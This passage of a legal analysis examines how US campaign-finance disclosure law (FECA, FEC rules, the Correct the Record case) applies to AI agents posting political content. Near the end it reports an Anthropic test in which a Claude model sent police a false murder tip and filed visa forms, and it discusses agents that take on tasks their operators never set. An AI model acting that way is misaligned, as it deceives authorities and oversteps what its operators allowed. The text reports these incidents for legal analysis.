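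There are good arguments against that reading. The definition refers to increasing the visibility of "the communication", which suggests a particular message, and the FEC's example is a boost for a single video. The reasoning from 2006 concerned speakers who must pay an intermediary each time they want to reach the public, whereas a subscriber pays once a month however much they post. Subscriptions may also include features unrelated to reach, so a subscriber may not have paid "in order to" gain visibility. And if the definition did cover subscriptions, an ordinary subscriber who wrote "Vote for Marsh" would have to add a full name and contact detail, which would be strange given that the FEC introduced the rules by promising individuals "almost no regulatory burdens".

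The purpose of the payment may be the best way to separate the cases. A person might subscribe for many reasons, but someone who buys 40 subscriptions for invented supporters is much more likely to be paying for reach, and an instruction to the agent to maximise views would be evidence of that. On this reading, the operator would need a disclaimer on all 2,000 posts a day, while most human subscribers would not need one. The reading is plausible, but neither the regulation nor the explanation published with it mentions subscriptions.

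A platform might also charge for the software connection that an agent uses to post. That fee buys the ability to publish rather than a larger audience, so it looks less like promotion and more like payment for placement, which the regulation doesn't define. An operator could ask the FEC for an advisory opinion on either kind of fee, but the FEC can't issue one until it regains its quorum.

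## Does the cost of running an agent have to be reported?

An individual who runs an agent as a volunteer probably doesn't have to report what it costs, but a political committee does. Reporting depends on spending, whether or not a post needs a disclaimer. In the standing example, the operator spends $60 a month on posts urging a vote for a candidate, which looks like an independent expenditure. The operator's best defence is the internet exemption for individuals' unpaid activity. Companies, PACs and groups that work with a campaign have less protection, and a federal appeals court narrowed it further in 2024.

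### When spending has to be reported

FECA sets one threshold for people and companies that are not political committees, another for groups that may become committees, and two more for large sums close to an election. The last column shows how many posts each threshold would buy at a tenth of a cent per post, the price in the standing example.

| Who spends | Threshold | Duty | Posts |
|---|---|---|---|
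| A person or company that is not a committee | More than $250 in a calendar year on independent expenditures | Quarterly report | 250,000 |
| Anyone, up to the 20th day before an election | $10,000 or more in independent expenditures on that election | Report within 48 hours | 10 million |
| Anyone, in the last 20 days | $1,000 or more in independent expenditures on that election | Report within 24 hours | 1 million |
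| A group whose major purpose is electing candidates | More than $1,000 raised or spent in a calendar year | Register as a political committee and file regular reports | 1 million |

Congress has not indexed these thresholds to inflation. Lowering them to cover agents that cost little to run would be legally risky, because courts have struck down some rules that required people to report very small amounts.

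The operator's payments total $240 after four months and $300 after five, so the fifth payment passes the $250 threshold. Someone who started on 1 August 2026 would have paid $240 for about 190,000 posts by election day, 3 November, and would owe no report even without an exemption. Someone who started a month earlier would pass the threshold with the November payment, but the report for that quarter would not be due until 31 January, almost three months after the vote. The FEC's regulation also applies the threshold separately to each election, so a primary partway through would restart the count.

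For an operator who does pass $250, the outcome depends on whether the $60 a month is an expenditure at all.

### The wording of the exemption

The exemption for individuals consists of two regulations with parallel wording, section 100.94 for contributions and section 100.155 for expenditures. The eCFR's *Exceptions to Contributions* gives the text of section 100.94.

The regulation applies to "an individual or a group of individuals" engaged in internet activities to influence a federal election, whether they act alone or in coordination with a candidate. The agent is not an individual, but the operator is, and that is enough if the law treats the operator as the one engaged in the activity. The broad definition of internet activities includes sending messages, blogging, "paying a nominal fee for the use of another person's website" and any other communication distributed online. The fee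 for the social media accounts may count as a nominal fee of this kind, although the regulation doesn't define "nominal".

The regulation first exempts the individual's "uncompensated personal services". Nobody pays the operator, so the time spent writing the agent's instructions is exempt. But this exemption covers very little of the activity in the standing example, because the operator does almost none of the work.

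The regulation also exempts the individual's use of "equipment or services" for uncompensated internet activities, whoever owns them. These include computers, software, domain names, internet service providers and any other technology that provides "access to or use of the Internet". An AI model is software, and it doesn't matter that the AI company usually owns the computers it runs on.

The exemption does not cover payments for public communications, such as a boosted post, unless the fee is nominal. It also excludes some payments for email lists.

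### Is the agent a volunteer's software or a substitute for the volunteer?

On one reading, the operator is a volunteer and the agent is equipment. The regulation names software without limiting what it may do, how much it may cost or how many messages it may send. A 2008 advisory opinion supports this reading. The FEC told VoterVoter.com, a company that helped individuals put political ads on television, that an individual's costs of creating an ad were exempt as long as that person did not also buy the airtime. By the same reasoning, the cost of generating text should be exempt.

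Calculating the cost would also be awkward. If the operator used the AI subscription mostly for work and a third of its use was for the campaign, the campaign's share would be $20 a month, or $240 a year, which is below the threshold. The operator would have to keep usage records to prove that share.

Under the other reading, the exemption does not cover the cost of running an agent because that falls outside its purpose. Its title refers to "uncompensated Internet activity by individuals", and the FEC said in 2006 that it wanted individual citizens to be able to speak freely online. A blogger uses a computer to publish their own words, whereas an agent writes the words, chooses the readers and answers them, so the operator supplies money in place of effort. An operator who paid a freelancer $60 a month to do the same job could not call the freelancer's work uncompensated. The end of the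 definition also supports this reading, because "access to or use of the Internet" suggests browsers and email programs more than a machine that does the writing.

The first reading is stronger. The regulation lists software by name, and the FEC did not limit the exemption to messages that a person writes. The comparison with a freelancer is also weaker than it looks, because the 2008 opinion exempted the costs of creating an ad without requiring the individual to do all the work. The second reading is a good argument for changing the rule, but a regulator would find it hard to use against someone who had relied on the current text. Neither the FEC nor a court has decided the point.

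Even if the second reading prevailed, some operators would have nothing to report, because running a free model on a laptop costs little more than electricity.

### Friends, companies and PACs

Suppose two friends pool $1,200 to run a larger version of the agent, solely to elect the candidate. They appear to be a political committee, which would have to register within ten days, appoint a treasurer and file regular reports. But the exemption covers "a group of individuals", and exempt costs are not expenditures. If the word "software" in the exemption includes the agent, none of the $1,200 counts towards the $1,000 threshold, and the friends do not have to register or report.

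A corporation usually can't use the exemption for individuals. The regulation makes an exception for companies that are wholly owned by individuals, engage primarily in internet activities and earn most of their income from those activities. An incorporated blog could qualify. A marketing agency that runs a political agent on the side probably could not, and neither could a start-up partly owned by an investment fund.

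The corporation might still argue that the cost of an unpaid post is exempt because the post itself is. In 2014 the FEC's lawyers accepted that argument in a case involving Checks and Balances for Economic Growth, a nonprofit corporation, advising that the cost of producing political videos it had posted for free on YouTube was not an expenditure. Three commissioners disagreed, but pursuing the case required four votes. If the argument fails, a corporation paying $60 a month has to report in the fifth month, like anyone else.

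A PAC has to report its costs anyway. Once its payments to one supplier pass $200 in a year, it must list them, so it would have to list a $60 monthly subscription in the fourth month. The regulation's exemption for individuals who use equipment doesn't cover committees that buy it. The FEC explained in 2006 that a committee's purchase of computers for people to campaign online remained an expenditure by the committee.

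### Correct the Record

For a PAC, it is harder to say whether the cost of unpaid posts becomes a contribution when the PAC plans them with a candidate. The main case on this question involved a large human staff, not software.

Correct the Record was a super PAC that supported Hillary Clinton in the 2016 presidential election. Super PACs may raise unlimited sums but may not give them to candidates. When Correct the Record split from its parent PAC in 2015, it announced that it would work directly with Clinton's campaign. Such coordination would ordinarily have turned its spending into illegal contributions. Correct the Record said the coordination rules didn't apply because it would not buy advertising and would publish its work online for free.

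The Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC in October 2016 that the group had spent up to $5.95 million in coordination with the campaign. At the time, the limit on contributions to a candidate was $2,700 per election. The alleged activities included:

- a 30-person "war room" that defended Clinton during a congressional hearing and sent out 18 news releases in one morning
- a poll taken during a Democratic debate
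- a project costing more than $1 million that hired former reporters, bloggers and designers to respond to Clinton's critics online
- a consulting firm that booked Clinton's supporters on radio and television
- a team that monitored the news and sent fact-checks to journalists.

Correct the Record called all of these costs inputs to unpaid internet posts. The FEC's lawyers disagreed, saying that most of the money had gone to expenses such as salaries, travel, rent and polling, and that posting a poll's results online did not retroactively exempt the cost of the poll.

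The FEC had only four of its six commissioners when it considered the complaint in 2019, and they split 2–2 on party lines. The two Republicans, Matthew Petersen and Caroline Hunter, voted against an investigation. They reasoned that the cost of producing a post could be a contribution only if the post itself was one. An unpaid post was not a contribution, so in their view neither were the staff time, electricity, travel and consultants behind it. They also refused to divide shared costs, such as rent, between online and offline work. For activities that clearly had nothing to do with the internet, they said there was too little evidence of coordination.

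### What the court decided

The Campaign Legal Center sued the FEC. At first the FEC lacked the four votes it needed to defend itself, so Correct the Record and Clinton's campaign defended the case instead. They lost in 2022, and the FEC, with new commissioners, appealed.

The appeals court ruled against the FEC in *Campaign Legal Center and Catherine Hinckley Kelley v. Federal Election Commission* on 9 July 2024. Judge Pillard (2024) wrote that the exemption could not cover costs "only tangentially related" to an eventual post. The court held that the two commissioners had ignored FECA's rule that coordinated spending counts as a contribution.

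The court's main example was a PAC that commissions a poll for a candidate and hands over the results, which counts as a contribution. Under the commissioners' theory, the PAC could avoid making a contribution by posting the results on a blog where the candidate could read them. Taken to its conclusion, the theory would also exempt an employee's whole salary if the employee spent part of the week blogging. When the judges asked where the exemption stopped, the FEC's lawyer replied that "we are not big on limits" when it comes to political speech.

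The court also relied on the FEC's 2006 explanation, in which the FEC warned that an organisation makes an in-kind contribution if it provides software and internet access specifically so that its employees can influence an election online. The court also found it unreasonable to dismiss the offline spending for lack of evidence when Correct the Record had publicly said that it was coordinating everything.

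But the decision left much of the exemption in place. The Campaign Legal Center did not challenge the rule that unpaid posts are not themselves contributions, and it accepted that some costs of producing them, such as making a video, were also exempt. The court said only that the commissioners had drawn the line between exempt and non-exempt costs in the wrong place, and it told the FEC to redraw it. Owens and McCoy (2024), in *FEC to Reconsider Regulation of Free Online Political Advocacy*, sensibly advised groups that coordinate with campaigns to reassess what they treat as exempt, but their statement that only "direct" costs remain exempt goes further than the court did.

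### Back at the FEC

On 10 October 2024 the FEC voted 4–2 against finding reason to believe that anyone had broken the law, and then 5–1 to dismiss the complaint, without drawing the line. In *Statement of Reasons*, Broussard, Dickerson and colleagues explained that the five-year deadline for penalties had passed, both committees had closed and the agency needed its money for newer cases. The FEC had itself allowed the committees to close during the lawsuit, which the four commissioners called an "administrative oversight".

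They also thought it unfair to set a binding standard in a case about one group and within the court's 30-day deadline, when even sophisticated campaigns had assumed for four elections that the broad exemption was the law. On 23 October the FEC voted 5–1 to have its lawyers draft a proposed rule on input costs.

The FEC's *Federal Election Commission's Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion for an Order* (2024) summarises separate statements by two commissioners. Sean Cooksey thought the cost of polling was too remote from a post to be exempt. He would generally exempt staffing, technology and design costs for internet communications, even if a group coordinated them with a candidate. Ellen Weintraub would have pursued the case. She wrote that the Commission had been too credulous at first and had decided in the end that too much time had passed.

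The Campaign Legal Center asked the district court to rule that the FEC had disobeyed, which would have let the group sue Correct the Record directly. Judge James Boasberg refused in *Campaign Legal Center, et al. v. Federal Election Commission* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). He held that the FEC could dismiss the complaint again for a different reason, and that starting work on a rule satisfied any remaining duty to clarify the exemption, but he criticised the agency's "procedural gamesmanship". The Campaign Legal Center appealed on 11 February 2025, according to an editor's note from the FEC (2024).

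The FEC lost its quorum two months later and has not adopted a rule. Groups therefore know that the 2019 interpretation was too broad, but they do not know which costs they may still leave out.

### The case for a broad exemption

Lee Goodman, a former FEC chair, argued in the appeal that regulating input costs would bring back a problem the agency had already tried to solve. *Brief Amicus Curiae of Lee E. Goodman* (2023) gives the example of Leo Smith, who owned a small web design business in Connecticut. In 1998, Smith built a website urging voters to defeat his congresswoman and asked the FEC whether it was an expenditure. The FEC said it was, and told him to count the domain name, hardware and utilities, and to work out what share of his computer's cost belonged to the site.

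The 2006 rule reversed that opinion for individuals' unpaid activity. During the same rulemaking, three advocacy groups proposed that content should lose the exemption if it cost more than, for example, $25,000 to prepare. The FEC did not adopt the threshold. Goodman takes this as evidence that the agency considered production costs and chose to regulate only fees paid to reach someone else's audience.

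Goodman and Woodson (2023), in *Technological Modernization*, made a similar case to the FEC on behalf of Citizens United, the conservative group whose lawsuit ended the federal ban on independent election spending by corporations. They wanted the staff and technology costs of unpaid posts to stay exempt, for organisations as well as individuals. They said most people in the field had long accepted that these costs were unregulated, and that political speech had flourished as a result. They also said nobody had documented a case of unpaid posts corrupting a public official.

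The Leo Smith episode is a good reason to exempt individuals. An operator with a laptop and a subscription would face the same calculations he did, made harder because AI companies often charge a flat fee that covers many uses. The episode is a weaker reason to exempt a super PAC, which employs accountants and already reports its spending. The FEC's 2006 warnings about committees' computers and employers' software also make it hard to argue that the agency meant to exempt every input cost.

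The claim about corruption is less persuasive when a group coordinates with a candidate. The danger then comes from the gift rather than the post, and a candidate may be just as grateful for $6 million of free staff work as for $6 million of television ads. Even the rejected $25,000 threshold would do little about agents, since $25,000 would pay for 25 million posts at the running example's price of a tenth of a cent each.

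### An agent that works with a campaign

If the operator in the standing example phoned the candidate's campaign manager every morning for advice, the posts would still not be coordinated communications, because they aren't public communications. The operator's costs would probably be exempt too, since section 100.94 expressly covers individuals who coordinate with a candidate. If the agent fell outside the exemption, the $60 a month would be an in-kind contribution well below the individual limit, and the campaign, not the operator, would have to report it.

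A PAC that did the same would face the question the court left open. Suppose a PAC works with a Senate campaign and spends $175,000 on an agent over a year. It pays $5,000 in model fees and $20,000 for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on chosen examples so that it writes in a particular way). The other $150,000 is the salary of an engineer who spends 60% of the year on the posting agent and 40% on the campaign's private voter database.

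| Cost | Amount | Under the 2019 interpretation | After the 2024 ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fees for unpaid posts | $5,000 | Exempt | Probably exempt |
| Fine-tuning the model to write posts | $20,000 | Exempt | Probably exempt, but less clearly |
| Engineer's work on the posting agent | $90,000 | Exempt | Unsettled |
| Engineer's work on the voter database | $60,000 | Arguably exempt as part of a shared salary | Contribution |

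Model fees have the strongest case for exemption, because the agent can't produce a post without them. They resemble the video production costs that the Campaign Legal Center accepted were exempt. The law-firm article *FEC Adopts New Rules for Internet Communications and Candidate Salaries* notes that the FEC also excluded "technology, or design costs to create the communication" from its rule on boosted posts. But that rule defines which posts are public communications, and under the 2024 ruling a cost may have to be reported even when the post isn't a public communication.

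Fine-tuning is close to design work if its only use is to improve the posts. It looks more like the debate poll if the PAC first pays for research into what voters think and trains the model on the results, because that research is useful to the campaign even if nothing is posted.

The engineer's pay is the hardest item. Cooksey would exempt the $90,000 as staffing for internet communications, but the FEC said in 2006 that a committee's payments to people who campaign online remain expenditures by the committee. The two positions can be reconciled, because an expenditure by a PAC is not automatically a contribution to a candidate. However, the court cited the FEC's similar statement about computers as a reason to read the exemption narrowly. If the engineer worked for an AI company and helped unpaid in the evenings, the work would be volunteering and would not count. If the company paid for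 the time, it would risk making a corporate contribution, which federal law forbids.

An agent can also produce opinion research, which Correct the Record had to buy separately. By posting thousands of messages and reading the replies, it learns which arguments work with which voters. If the PAC sends those findings to the campaign, it has supplied research much like the poll, and that research should not be exempt just because it came from free posts. Giving the campaign the trained model would be a gift of software, valued under the law like any other gift.

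The PAC must report the whole $175,000 as its own spending. The dispute is over how much of it is also a contribution, which the campaign must disclose too. If the PAC is a super PAC, the contribution is illegal.

### What a report would show

When a PAC reports a payment, it lists the supplier's name and address, the date, the amount and a short description of the purpose. For an agent, the entry might list an AI company, $60 and "software subscription". Candidates who have reported OpenAI subscriptions have disclosed about as much. The PAC doesn't have to file the posts, count them or list the accounts, so the entry would look the same whether the software drafted thank-you letters or posted 60,000 messages a month.

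A PAC's report names the candidate whom the spending supports or opposes if the PAC classifies the payment as an independent expenditure, but not if it classifies the payment as an operating expense. The Campaign Legal Center accused Last Best Place PAC of listing advertising costs as operating expenses even though at least one of the ads expressly called for a candidate's election or defeat. The FEC dismissed the complaint, but a federal court ruled for the Campaign Legal Center in June 2025, according to the FEC's summary of the case. People could find those ads and compare them with the PAC's filings, but an agent's posts under invented names would be much harder to connect to a subscription fee.

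Correct the Record's filings had a similar weakness on a larger scale. It reported spending nearly $10 million in the 2016 election but did not identify any of it as a contribution to Clinton's campaign.

If the exemption did not apply, an individual operator's report would reveal more in one respect, because it would give the operator's name and address, the companies paid and the candidate supported. A journalist could learn from it that this person had spent $300 to help elect a senator. But the report still wouldn't list the 40 accounts, so a voter who had argued with one of them couldn't match that account to the filing.

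## Who is the sponsor when the software decides what to post?

The operator is usually the sponsor, because the operator pays for the agent and sets its goal. A candidate who lets a copywriter draft an ad still sponsors it, and the same is true when software picks the words. The law is harder to apply when nobody told the agent to campaign. Under FECA, a payment is an expenditure only if a person makes it "for the purpose of influencing" a federal election, and an operator who wanted followers or restaurant bookings may have had no such purpose.

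Being the sponsor doesn't by itself create a duty to disclose. The operator in the running example sponsors every post and still owes no disclaimer. Sponsorship matters once something else triggers the rules, such as a boosted post or spending that no exemption covers.

### Why the agent itself can't be the sponsor

FECA puts its duties on a "person" (52 U.S.C. 30101(11)), a term that doesn't cover software. The FEC also uses "agent" in its older legal sense. 11 CFR 109.3 (reproduced on FindLaw) defines an agent as "any person who has actual authority, either express or implied" to do certain things for a candidate or party, such as asking someone to produce an ad. Software therefore can't be this kind of agent, however much freedom a campaign gives it.

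The general law of agency leads to the same result. Under the standard definition in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agency relationship exists when one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other consents. Software can't consent, so it doesn't meet this definition. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes an apparent consensus that AI agents cannot be agents at common law.

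*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes making AI agents "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily any rights. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* defends the proposal. If Congress applied it to FECA, the FEC could accuse an agent itself of leaving off a disclaimer. Voters would gain little unless the disclaimer named the person or organisation paying for the agent.

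FECA's disclosure rules apply to PACs, companies and private citizens as well as to candidates and their agents. *The Regulatory Vacuum in AI-Amplified Influence Operations* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) describes the FEC's authority under FECA as limited to candidates and their agents, which would leave out PACs and private firms. That description fits part of the ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, but not the disclosure rules.

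The narrow definition of an agent matters most when two pieces of software deal with each other. Suppose a PAC's AI agent asks the Marsh campaign's AI agent which issues need attention, and the reply suggests an ad about the county hospital. Spending can count as coordinated if the candidate, the campaign or "their agents" suggested the message. The better answer is that the campaign itself made the suggestion through its software, as it would through an automatic email reply, even though the software is not literally one of its "agents" under that definition.

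That answer is weaker if nobody at the campaign gave the software a role in dealing with outside groups. Before Congress rewrote the law in 2002, the FEC also counted people as a campaign's agents if they had "apparent authority", meaning that their position made it reasonably appear that they could authorise spending. The FEC later dropped that test and, after a public hearing in 2005, again chose to leave it out. A campaign whose software acted outside its assigned role could ask for the same treatment as one whose intern did so.

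### The operator and the other candidates

An operator pays for the agent, sets its goal and can switch it off. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) use "principal" for the individual or group on whose behalf an AI agent acts. In the running example, the principal is the operator. If a PAC employee types in a goal that the PAC has chosen, the principal is the PAC.

A funder who chooses the candidate and hires the operator to do the work is the sponsor, and the operator is a contractor, much like a printing company. A donor who supports an operation that someone else runs is a contributor. The donor's name may still be disclosed, because an operator who has to report must name anyone who gave more than $200 to further the independent expenditures. A foundation that gives a grant for AI research and later learns that the money went to posts for Marsh didn't pay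 to influence an election.

Companies that build agents usually sell a service. Chiacchiaro's *Generative AI and Electoral Communications* describes Ashley, an AI phone caller that the company Civox built for Shamaine Daniels, a candidate in a 2024 Democratic congressional primary in Pennsylvania. Because Daniels was seeking the votes, her campaign, not Civox, would ordinarily be responsible for the calls.

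A vendor becomes the sponsor if it chooses which candidate to promote. Suppose a vendor sells an agent for scheduling social media posts and secretly instructs it to promote Marsh. The customers are paying for a scheduling tool, so only the vendor is spending money to help Marsh.

The company that supplies the underlying model is further removed. It sells access to many kinds of customers and doesn't set their goals. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading model companies, both barred customers from using their models for political campaigning, which makes it hard to call them sponsors of that use. A super PAC supporting Dean Phillips for president broke OpenAI's rule that year when it built a chatbot on ChatGPT that imitated Phillips's voice, and the chatbot soon went offline.

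A model company would be the sponsor if it ran the agent itself, or if it paid to train a model to favour Marsh. It wouldn't be the sponsor just because its training data made the model lean towards one party, since nobody paid for that lean. State lawmakers have also focused on users. None of the 14 state deepfake laws that Chiacchiaro examined in May 2024 holds the maker of the AI tool or model responsible.

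Washington State's deepfake law also separates the sponsor from the platform. The sponsor is liable, but the medium that carries the message is liable only if it removes a disclosure or alters the message so that it becomes a deepfake. Federal law has no such provision on AI, but a platform that carries everyone's posts on ordinary terms isn't spending money to elect anyone. It would look more like a sponsor if its managers chose to show the agent's posts to more people, at no charge, to help Marsh.

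In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) would divide responsibility for harms such as defamation among the companies that train, adapt and host a model and the people who use it. Disclosure needs a narrower answer because a disclaimer has to identify who paid, and one name would be more informative to voters than a list of five companies.

### When the money passes through an agency

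Suppose a PAC pays an agency $50,000 for "digital outreach". The agency pays $5,000 of that to a contractor, who runs an agent with 400 accounts supporting Marsh. The PAC is the sponsor, because the others are spending its money on its behalf. The PAC's report lists the agency, but the FEC generally doesn't require committees to list what their suppliers pay subcontractors, so an accurate report can omit the contractor, like the accounts.

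The PAC may not know that the agency used AI, but it should still count as the sponsor because it paid for help in an election and left the method to others. Agency law treats people who act through human representatives in a similar way. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that a principal who gives an agent wide discretion has to accept the agent's reasonable acts, even if the principal later regrets giving that discretion.

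If no committee is at the top of the chain, the public may not even learn the agency's name. The Hacking But Legal newsletter article *Paid, Hidden, and Legal* describes "the domestic operator who buys the look of independent civic speech" and finds no federal law that clearly applies. The Foreign Agents Registration Act covers people who work for a foreign principal. The Federal Trade Commission regulates commercial endorsements, and fraud statutes require a scheme to obtain money or property.

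The newsletter calls this the largest unpoliced channel of paid political persuasion in American life. That is hard to check because the payments are hidden. The newsletter also makes the law sound slightly weaker than it is. A wealthy donor who secretly pays an agency for posts reading "Vote for Marsh" is probably making an independent expenditure and would have to report it. The gap in the law is much wider for posts that praise or attack a candidate without asking for votes.

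An intermediary might have no human staff. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) points out that in several states an AI system can lawfully run a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. FECA's definition of a person includes "any other organization", so such a company could pay for a boosted post and put its own name on the disclaimer. The disclaimer wouldn't reveal who set up and funded the company.

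### What contract law does with a program's decisions

Contract law has dealt for decades with programs that make decisions without human review. According to *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), 49 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which recognises "electronic agents". Ayres and Balkin quote Connecticut's version, under which such programs can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A company whose ordering software buys 1,000 chairs overnight can't cancel the deal by showing that no employee knew about it.

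Gervais and Nay explain that a contract's required intent comes from the decision to deploy the software for transactions. They find the same approach elsewhere in the law. Courts convict corporations, which have no minds, by attributing intent to them, and principals are liable for acts they neither foresaw nor wanted. Ayres and Balkin propose that the law presume an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, and hold the people who use it to a standard of reasonable care. They argue that people generally shouldn't be able to reduce their legal duty by replacing a human agent with an AI one.

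Much of this reasoning carries over to elections, but contract law is a good guide to whose act a purchase was and a much weaker guide to why the money was spent. An operator who deploys an agent to campaign shows a political purpose by doing so, and leaving the posts unread doesn't excuse the operator. A company that deploys software to buy chairs shows only an intention to buy things. If the software spent the money on electing Marsh, contract law might hold the company to the purchase, but the company still wouldn't have set out to influence an election.

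The voters whom disclosure law protects are also in a different position from a furniture seller, who knows which company placed the order and relies on it. A voter reading a post from an invented account doesn't know that anyone is behind it, so apparent authority is little help. That doctrine depends on what an outsider reasonably believes a principal has authorised.

Simon Chesterman, quoted in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that agency law stops being useful just when AI becomes fast, autonomous and opaque enough to cause the most trouble. He reasons that principals aren't liable for acts beyond an agent's actual or apparent authority. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), principals typically try to escape liability by arguing either that the agent exceeded its authority or that the agency relationship never existed. The first argument doesn't always work, even with human agents.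 *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) notes that a principal may be liable even when the agent departed from instructions.

### Four instructions, from explicit to none

In each of these examples, the operator pays $60 a month and the agent ends up posting "Vote for Marsh", which is express advocacy whether a person or a program writes it. The internet exemption may excuse an individual operator from reporting in any example, so the table covers only purpose.

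| What the operator asks for | Why the agent posts about Marsh | Did the operator pay to influence an election? |
|---|---|---|
| Help Marsh win | That was the goal | Yes |
| Build support for a bill to protect rural hospitals | Marsh backs the bill | Probably, if the agent was free to choose its methods |
| Win as many followers as possible | Political posts attract followers | Probably not at first |
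| Manage a restaurant's bookings and social media | Nobody knows | No |

The operator who asks the agent to help Marsh win has an obvious purpose, and that purpose covers posts the operator never imagined. It makes little difference if the agent disobeys an instruction. If the operator tells it to discuss Marsh's record without asking for votes, and it asks for votes anyway, the operator could argue that the agent exceeded its authority. But the $60 went towards helping Marsh from the start, and the test for express advocacy depends on the words of the post.

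The operator who wants to protect rural hospitals might honestly say that they weren't trying to influence the election. *Buckley v. Valeo* weakens that defence. The Supreme Court worried that the phrase "for the purpose of influencing" was too vague. For people and groups other than candidates and political committees, it therefore read the reporting duty to cover only money used for express advocacy. Under that reading, a court could look mainly at what the money bought rather than at what the operator intended. But the Court was narrowing the law, so it isn't clear that express advocacy is enough when the payer had no electoral purpose.

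Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, the operator would probably be responsible. Anyone who tells an agent to promote a bill weeks before an election and lets it choose its methods should expect it to support candidates who back the bill. An operator who told the agent to stay out of elections has a much better defence.

The phrase "for the purpose of influencing" is hard to apply when the operator asks only for followers. The agent tries posts about football, cooking and the Marsh race, finds that the political ones do best, and drops the rest. The operator's first $60 paid for followers. But the subscription renews every month, and once the operator has seen the posts, the next $60 pays for an agent that the operator knows is campaigning.

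Knowledge still isn't quite the same as purpose. Gervais and Nay list the four mental states (purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence) in the Model Penal Code, an influential template for American criminal law. FECA isn't written in those terms, but "for the purpose of" most naturally means purpose, the most demanding of the four. Someone who keeps paying because the follower count is rising may know that the posts help Marsh without caring whether they do.

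This gives operators a reason not to read the posts, so that they never learn about them. It also encourages operators to use pretexts. An operator who asks for "followers among undecided voters in Marsh's district" wants more than followers. To identify a pretext, an investigator would need the agent's instructions and evidence such as the timing of the posts and the audience the operator chose.

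Lazar and Cuéllar distinguish task-autonomy, the ability to carry out a task without supervision, from role-autonomy, which includes choosing the tasks. Their 2025 paper concentrates on agents with a lot of task-autonomy and limited role-autonomy. An agent that runs a restaurant's accounts and endorses a candidate, when the owner didn't ask for anything political, has gone further and given itself a new task.

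Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) is evidence that agents do things their operators didn't ask for, though the report isn't about elections. In one test, Anthropic had its Claude Haiku 4.5 model invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved murder, the model sent the police a false tip claiming to have seen someone matching the description. According to passages quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

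Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department form, according to a New York Times report cited in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). The department processed none of them, and Anthropic said all the cases it had found had minimal effects.

Anthropic's list of forbidden acts left out the one that mattered, and a restaurant owner is even less likely to think of forbidding political endorsements. It was easy to tell whose software it was. Anthropic notified the agencies involved and switched off live internet access for its internal tests. But because Anthropic both operated the software and supplied the model, the episode is little help in deciding how to divide responsibility when the operator and the supplier are different companies.

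The restaurant owner's $60 isn't an expenditure, because it paid for bookings and publicity. But if the agent also controls an advertising budget and spends $20 of it boosting the post, the post may need a disclaimer, because the FEC's rule has no exception for accidents. The owner could reply that the underlying statute covers payments made "for the purpose of financing" such a message, and that this budget was for promoting a restaurant. If that argument failed, the ad would be unlawful without a disclaimer, even though the owner would have nothing to report.

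If the owner finds the post and leaves it up, nothing in FECA clearly makes them its sponsor. Election law does attach consequences to silence elsewhere. Under the eCFR's definition of a candidate, a person becomes one if the FEC notifies them that someone else has raised or spent more than $5,000 on their behalf and they don't disavow the activity in writing within 30 days. A similar rule for operators would let an honest owner easily avoid being treated as the sponsor by disavowing the post, and would make it harder for a dishonest owner to keep blaming the software.

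### Is it enough to hold the operator responsible?

The Congressional Research Service says ordinary disclaimer rules appear to cover AI-made ads, which implies that no new theory of sponsorship is needed. Gervais and Nay conclude more broadly that attributing software's conduct to people achieves in practice what legal personhood for AI would. This is convincing as a way to find someone to hold responsible, because every agent runs on an account that somebody opened or a computer that somebody owns, even if investigators struggle to identify that person.

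Shruti Rajagopalan is less confident. An abstract by Rajagopalan, published in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), also rejects personhood as the answer, but for a different reason. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all held legal personality, but each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. AI agents can act without legal personality, and sometimes no identifiable human bears responsibility. Gervais and Nay also accept that in some deployments no individual can plausibly have intended the precise act.

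That concession is a serious problem for any rule that depends on intent. Of the state deepfake laws that Chiacchiaro examined, all but Idaho's and New York's required intent, usually to injure a candidate or influence the result. Chiacchiaro points out that a rule that requires intent would not cover false information about when and where to vote if a model produced it by mistake.

Lawmakers could replace purpose with an objective test of whether a reasonable operator would have expected the agent to campaign. That would cover the hospital bill and many of the accounts that chase followers, but usually not the restaurant owner. The main objection is that it would catch careless people as well as dishonest ones. Ayres and Balkin acknowledge that courts often consider a speaker's actual intent so that people aren't frightened out of lawful speech, but they reply that software can't be frightened.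 However, a disclosure duty would fall on the human operator, who might stop letting an agent post at all rather than risk a complaint to the FEC.

Accidental endorsements probably don't justify that burden. Disclosure is supposed to tell voters who is trying to persuade them, and nobody was trying to persuade them with the restaurant's post. Adding the owner's name could even mislead readers into thinking the post was the owner's opinion. A label identifying the author as software would be more useful.

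Deliberate campaigns disguised as accidents are a bigger worry. An operator who wants to help Marsh can give the agent a vague goal, avoid reading the posts and blame the software if anyone asks. The FEC would need the agent's instructions to prove that the operator intended the posts to help Marsh, and those instructions may exist only on the operator's laptop.

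## Does it matter how many people the messages reach?

Federal disclosure law treats an unpaid online post the same however many people see it. For broadcast ads, letters, phone calls and political committees' emails, the law does set numerical thresholds. Most of them count copies of a message, which works badly when an agent can write a new message for every voter.

The table gives the thresholds in the regulations as they stood in mid-2026.

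| Message | Threshold | Who needs a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| Broadcast, cable or satellite ad naming a federal candidate shortly before an election | 50,000 people in the candidate's state or district can receive it | Anyone |
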